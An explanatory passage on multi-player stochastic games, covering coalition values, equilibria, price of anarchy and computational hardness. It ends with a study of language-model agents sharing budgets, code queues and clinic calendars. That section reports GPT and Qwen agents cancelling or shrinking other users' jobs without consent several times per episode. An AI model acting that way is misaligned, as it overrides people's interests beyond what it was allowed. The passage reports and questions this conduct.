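With three or more players, every group could threaten the rest. In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, Chen, Richley and colleagues (2023) compute how far each group could push its total return above everyone else's, then average these figures over the groups each player could belong to. In one version, a group's threat covers the whole future of the game, while in the other it covers a single step, after which the players receive their agreed values. The two versions give the same values for two players but can differ for three. Each satisfies a reasonable-looking axiom that the other violates, so deciding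 who gets what still requires a choice between them.

Chen and colleagues prove that the one-step version has a unique solution in every two-player game and in three-player games with two states. They conjecture that the solution is unique in general. In their test games, the two versions usually ranked the players in the same order but could prescribe quite different payments. Chen and colleagues handled a twelve-player game, which has 4,095 possible groups of players, by sampling 3,000 of the groups.

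### What equilibrium can settle

If nobody can enforce an agreement, the players need a joint policy that each has a reason to follow. The two-room game with rewards of (5, 0.5) has three stationary equilibria:

- Both always stay, for returns of (10, 10).
- Both always move, for returns of (45, 4.5).
- Player 1 moves with probability 0.58 at each step and player 2 with probability 0.027, for returns of about (9.7, 4.2).

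The third is worse for both players than either of the others. The equilibrium condition rules out a permanent mismatch, but it doesn't determine whether the players stay or move, which is what they disagree about.

Players who remember the past can also reach compromises. Suppose both move when a shared biased coin lands heads, which has probability 1/11 at each step, and otherwise stay. This gives returns of (27.5, 7.25). On heads, player 2 would rather wait for the next toss, which is worth 0.9 × 7.25, or about 6.5, than accept 4.5. The players can deter deviations with two threats. If player 2 ignores the coin, both move at every later step, which leaves player 2 with 4.05. If player 1 ignores it, both stay forever, which leaves player 1 with 9. Each threat is credible because it is a switch to another equilibrium.

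The folk theorem generalises this kind of argument. Roughly, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game with one state can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Dutta extended the theorem to stochastic games in 1995 under further conditions. The achievable long-run average payoffs, and the lowest long-run average the others can force on each player, must not depend on the starting state. The payoffs must also differ enough between players for the group to punish one without punishing everybody equally.

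The two-room game fails the first condition. From room one, the players can average anything between (1, 1) and (5, 0.5) per step, but from room two they can only get (5, 0.5). Threats work only while the players are in room one. If the game occasionally moved them back to room one, the starting room would stop mattering in the long run. A sufficiently patient player 1 would then also have a reason to make payments in room two, because player 2 could respond to a missed payment by refusing to move next time.

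The folk theorem shows that cooperation can be sustained in equilibrium, but it allows so many outcomes that it predicts very little. Some researchers have therefore computed which returns equilibria can reach when strategies can depend on past play, and then used a bargaining solution to choose among them.

#### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much the players could lose by settling at the wrong equilibrium. It is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, so it depends on the welfare function. Among the deterministic equilibria of the (5, 0.5) game, staying is the worst if welfare is the sum of the returns, and the price of anarchy is 49.5/20, or about 2.5. If welfare is the smaller return, moving is the worst, and the price of anarchy is 10/4.5, or about 2.2.

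A related ratio, the price of stability, uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. It is 1 here under either measure, so the players could reach the best outcome without enforcement if they agreed on which outcome that was. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium gives a total payoff of 2, while the highest possible total is 6, so both ratios are 3. Agreeing on a welfare function wouldn't help there unless the players could also commit to cooperating.

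Theorists have found upper limits on the price of anarchy for some kinds of game. In one-shot routing games where the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of drivers, the total delay at an equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum. Stochastic games in general have no such limit. In the team version of the two-room game, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the reward in room two, because always staying remains an equilibrium however large that reward is.

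#### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

A stationary equilibrium always exists in these games, but computing one can be intractable. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that the problem is in the complexity class PPAD, like the one-state version. They also proved that it stays PPAD-hard even if only one player acts in each state. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

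With three or more players, the problem of finding a stationary equilibrium can be in PPAD only if approximate equilibria are allowed. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) constructs three-player games, with one player acting at a time, whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities, which can't be written exactly as fractions. When two players act in turn, an equilibrium with rational probabilities always exists, and finding it exactly is PPAD-complete.

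In a one-state game, the players can avoid this difficulty by settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium. A shared device draws a joint action and tells each player which action to take. Before hearing this recommendation, each player either commits to following it or opts out and acts independently. The device is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by opting out. A linear program finds one quickly, and if every player uses a standard no-regret learning rule, their average play approaches the set of such equilibria.

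With several states, the shortcut fails if the device must use the same rule every time the players visit a state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that even finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players and a fixed discount factor. The games used in the proof have only one active player in each state. The device therefore has nothing to correlate, and the players' individual strategies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium.

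This left open whether the hardness came entirely from that special structure. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) showed that it doesn't. Correlation does matter in games where both players affect the rewards but one controls all the transitions, and the problem is still PPAD-complete with two actions per player.

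Both hardness results hold for a constant margin of error if the condition is that no player can gain by opting out from any state. If the condition applies only on average over the starting states, the proofs for a constant margin also need an assumption called PCP for PPAD, which says that a certain circuit problem stays hard even if a solution may break a small fraction of the constraints. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (October 2026) still treats this assumption as a conjecture. Without it, Farina and colleagues prove hardness only for a margin that shrinks as the game grows.

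The problem becomes easy again if the device may use the number of steps played so far. Because later rewards count for less, a planner can ignore everything after some step H. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, rewards after the first 46 steps make up less than 1% of the total weight. The planner finds a coarse correlated equilibrium for step H, uses the resulting values as the future payoffs for the step before, and works backwards. Daskalakis and colleagues also give a method for learning such policies when the game is unknown, and the amount of play it needs grows only linearly with the number of players.

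Farina and colleagues point out that when one player controls the transitions, the players can instead use a shared random seed to draw a complete joint policy at the start and then follow it throughout. No-regret learning efficiently finds a suitable distribution over these policies. The two-room lottery that chooses once between always moving and always staying has the same form.

A planner who controls all the players and has chosen a weighted sum of their payoffs to maximise can solve the problem in polynomial time. But if the players don't agree on a welfare function and look for a stationary joint policy that each will accept, there is probably no efficient general solution.

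### Games close to common interest

Many real groups have interests that differ only slightly, and some guarantees for teams still hold approximately for them. Suppose each player's reward always stays within δ of some common reward, and the players share a discount factor γ. Each player's return is then within δ/(1 − γ) of the common return, so a joint policy that maximises the common return gives each player within 2δ/(1 − γ) of the best return it could get from any joint policy. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this difference is at most 2. Emmons and colleagues' result for players who share a policy is similarly robust, because small departures from a common payoff create only small gains from deviating.

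A Markov α-potential game similarly relaxes the definition of a potential game. When one player changes policy, the change in the potential Φ has to match the change in that player's value only to within α. At a maximum of Φ, no player's change of policy can raise Φ, so no player can gain more than α by deviating. *Markov Population Potential Game* (Liu, Zhang and Yao, 2026) reports that every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions is an α-potential game for some α, but that α may be arbitrarily large, so calling a game α-potential is informative only if the value of α is also given.

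The two-room game shows how large α can be. As in the (3, 2) version, both players start by staying, then switch to moving and back, one change at a time. With rewards of (5, 0.5), the gains to the player who switches are −10, +4.5, −45 and +10, for a total of −40.5. A potential would have to return to its starting value, so the errors over the four changes must total at least 40.5, and α must be at least 10.1. The guarantee then allows player 2 to gain 10.1 by deviating, although no joint policy gives player 2 more than 10. In the (3, 2) version, the same argument shows only that α must be at least 2.25.

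Etesami's recent bounds on how much players could gain by deviating apply to this wider class. Part of each bound shrinks with more play at the same rates as before, but the part due to α remains however long the players continue. If they update at every step, the method can amplify that part, but α adds to the bound only once if the potential is the discounted sum of some function of states and actions. The bounds still guarantee only an approximate equilibrium, so they give no reason to prefer moving over staying.

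### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Stastny and colleagues trained small policies on simple games in 2021. Since then, people have begun to delegate real work to language-model agents, which may have to share a budget or a calendar with other people's agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this situation with up to five frontier models in 77 scenarios. They compared a coordinator, meaning one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. The scenarios fall into four settings:

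- **Computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible.
- **Merge queue.** Four programmers want their code fixes added to a shared project before a deadline, and there isn't time to test them all. The score is the value of the fixes that get in.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients need appointments in a full calendar. A case succeeds if the clinic sees the urgent patient in time and rebooks the patient who gives up a slot.
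- **Personal assistants.** A group of 4, 8 or 16 people places a shared order or books a trip. The test is whether the final booking respects one person's explicit request, such as paying more than an even share.

The table gives the average percentage scores for the two Claude models in the first three settings, where teams could exchange messages.

| Setting | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
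|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merge queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the fourth setting, coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams. Teams without messages scored even lower on the computing budget, at 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, where agents could also leave shared notes on patients, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with messages for every model except GPT-5.6-terra.

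The gap resembles a price of anarchy, with the coordinator in place of the true optimum, but nothing indicates that the teams had reached an equilibrium. The measure is also only one possible welfare function. In the budget setting, the researchers assigned a value to each job, and the agents had to infer each job's importance from the deadlines and consequences their users described. A lower total shows that the group did worse by this measure, but some users may still have done better with their own agent.

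GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. A user whose job was cancelled could reasonably object to a score that counts this as an improvement. Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, also judged whether the other agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

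Much of the shortfall doesn't seem to come from conflicting interests. In budget teams of 4, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did. In the personal-assistant setting, the request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed episodes, but in only 47–67% of them the agent had the message in view when it committed. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 46% for rerunning them unchanged.

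Other remedies worked by telling the agents what to prioritise. In the merge queue, teams merged the more valuable fix first in only 19–49% of pairs, compared with 97–100% for coordinators. When the researchers gave every agent the release manager's priority order and had a team lead drop the last fix, teams reached 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinators, though this was over only five episodes per scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order and no lead. In the budget setting, teams of 4 and 8 also outperformed the coordinator when a lead was told to rank jobs by value, but teams of 16 did not.

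In the clinic, the strongest set of instructions told agents to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, again above the coordinators. The coordinators in the table did not have these instructions, so teams may not be better when both have the same guidance. The results do show that separate agents can serve a group well when someone with authority has already decided whose needs come first. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces often have no such person.
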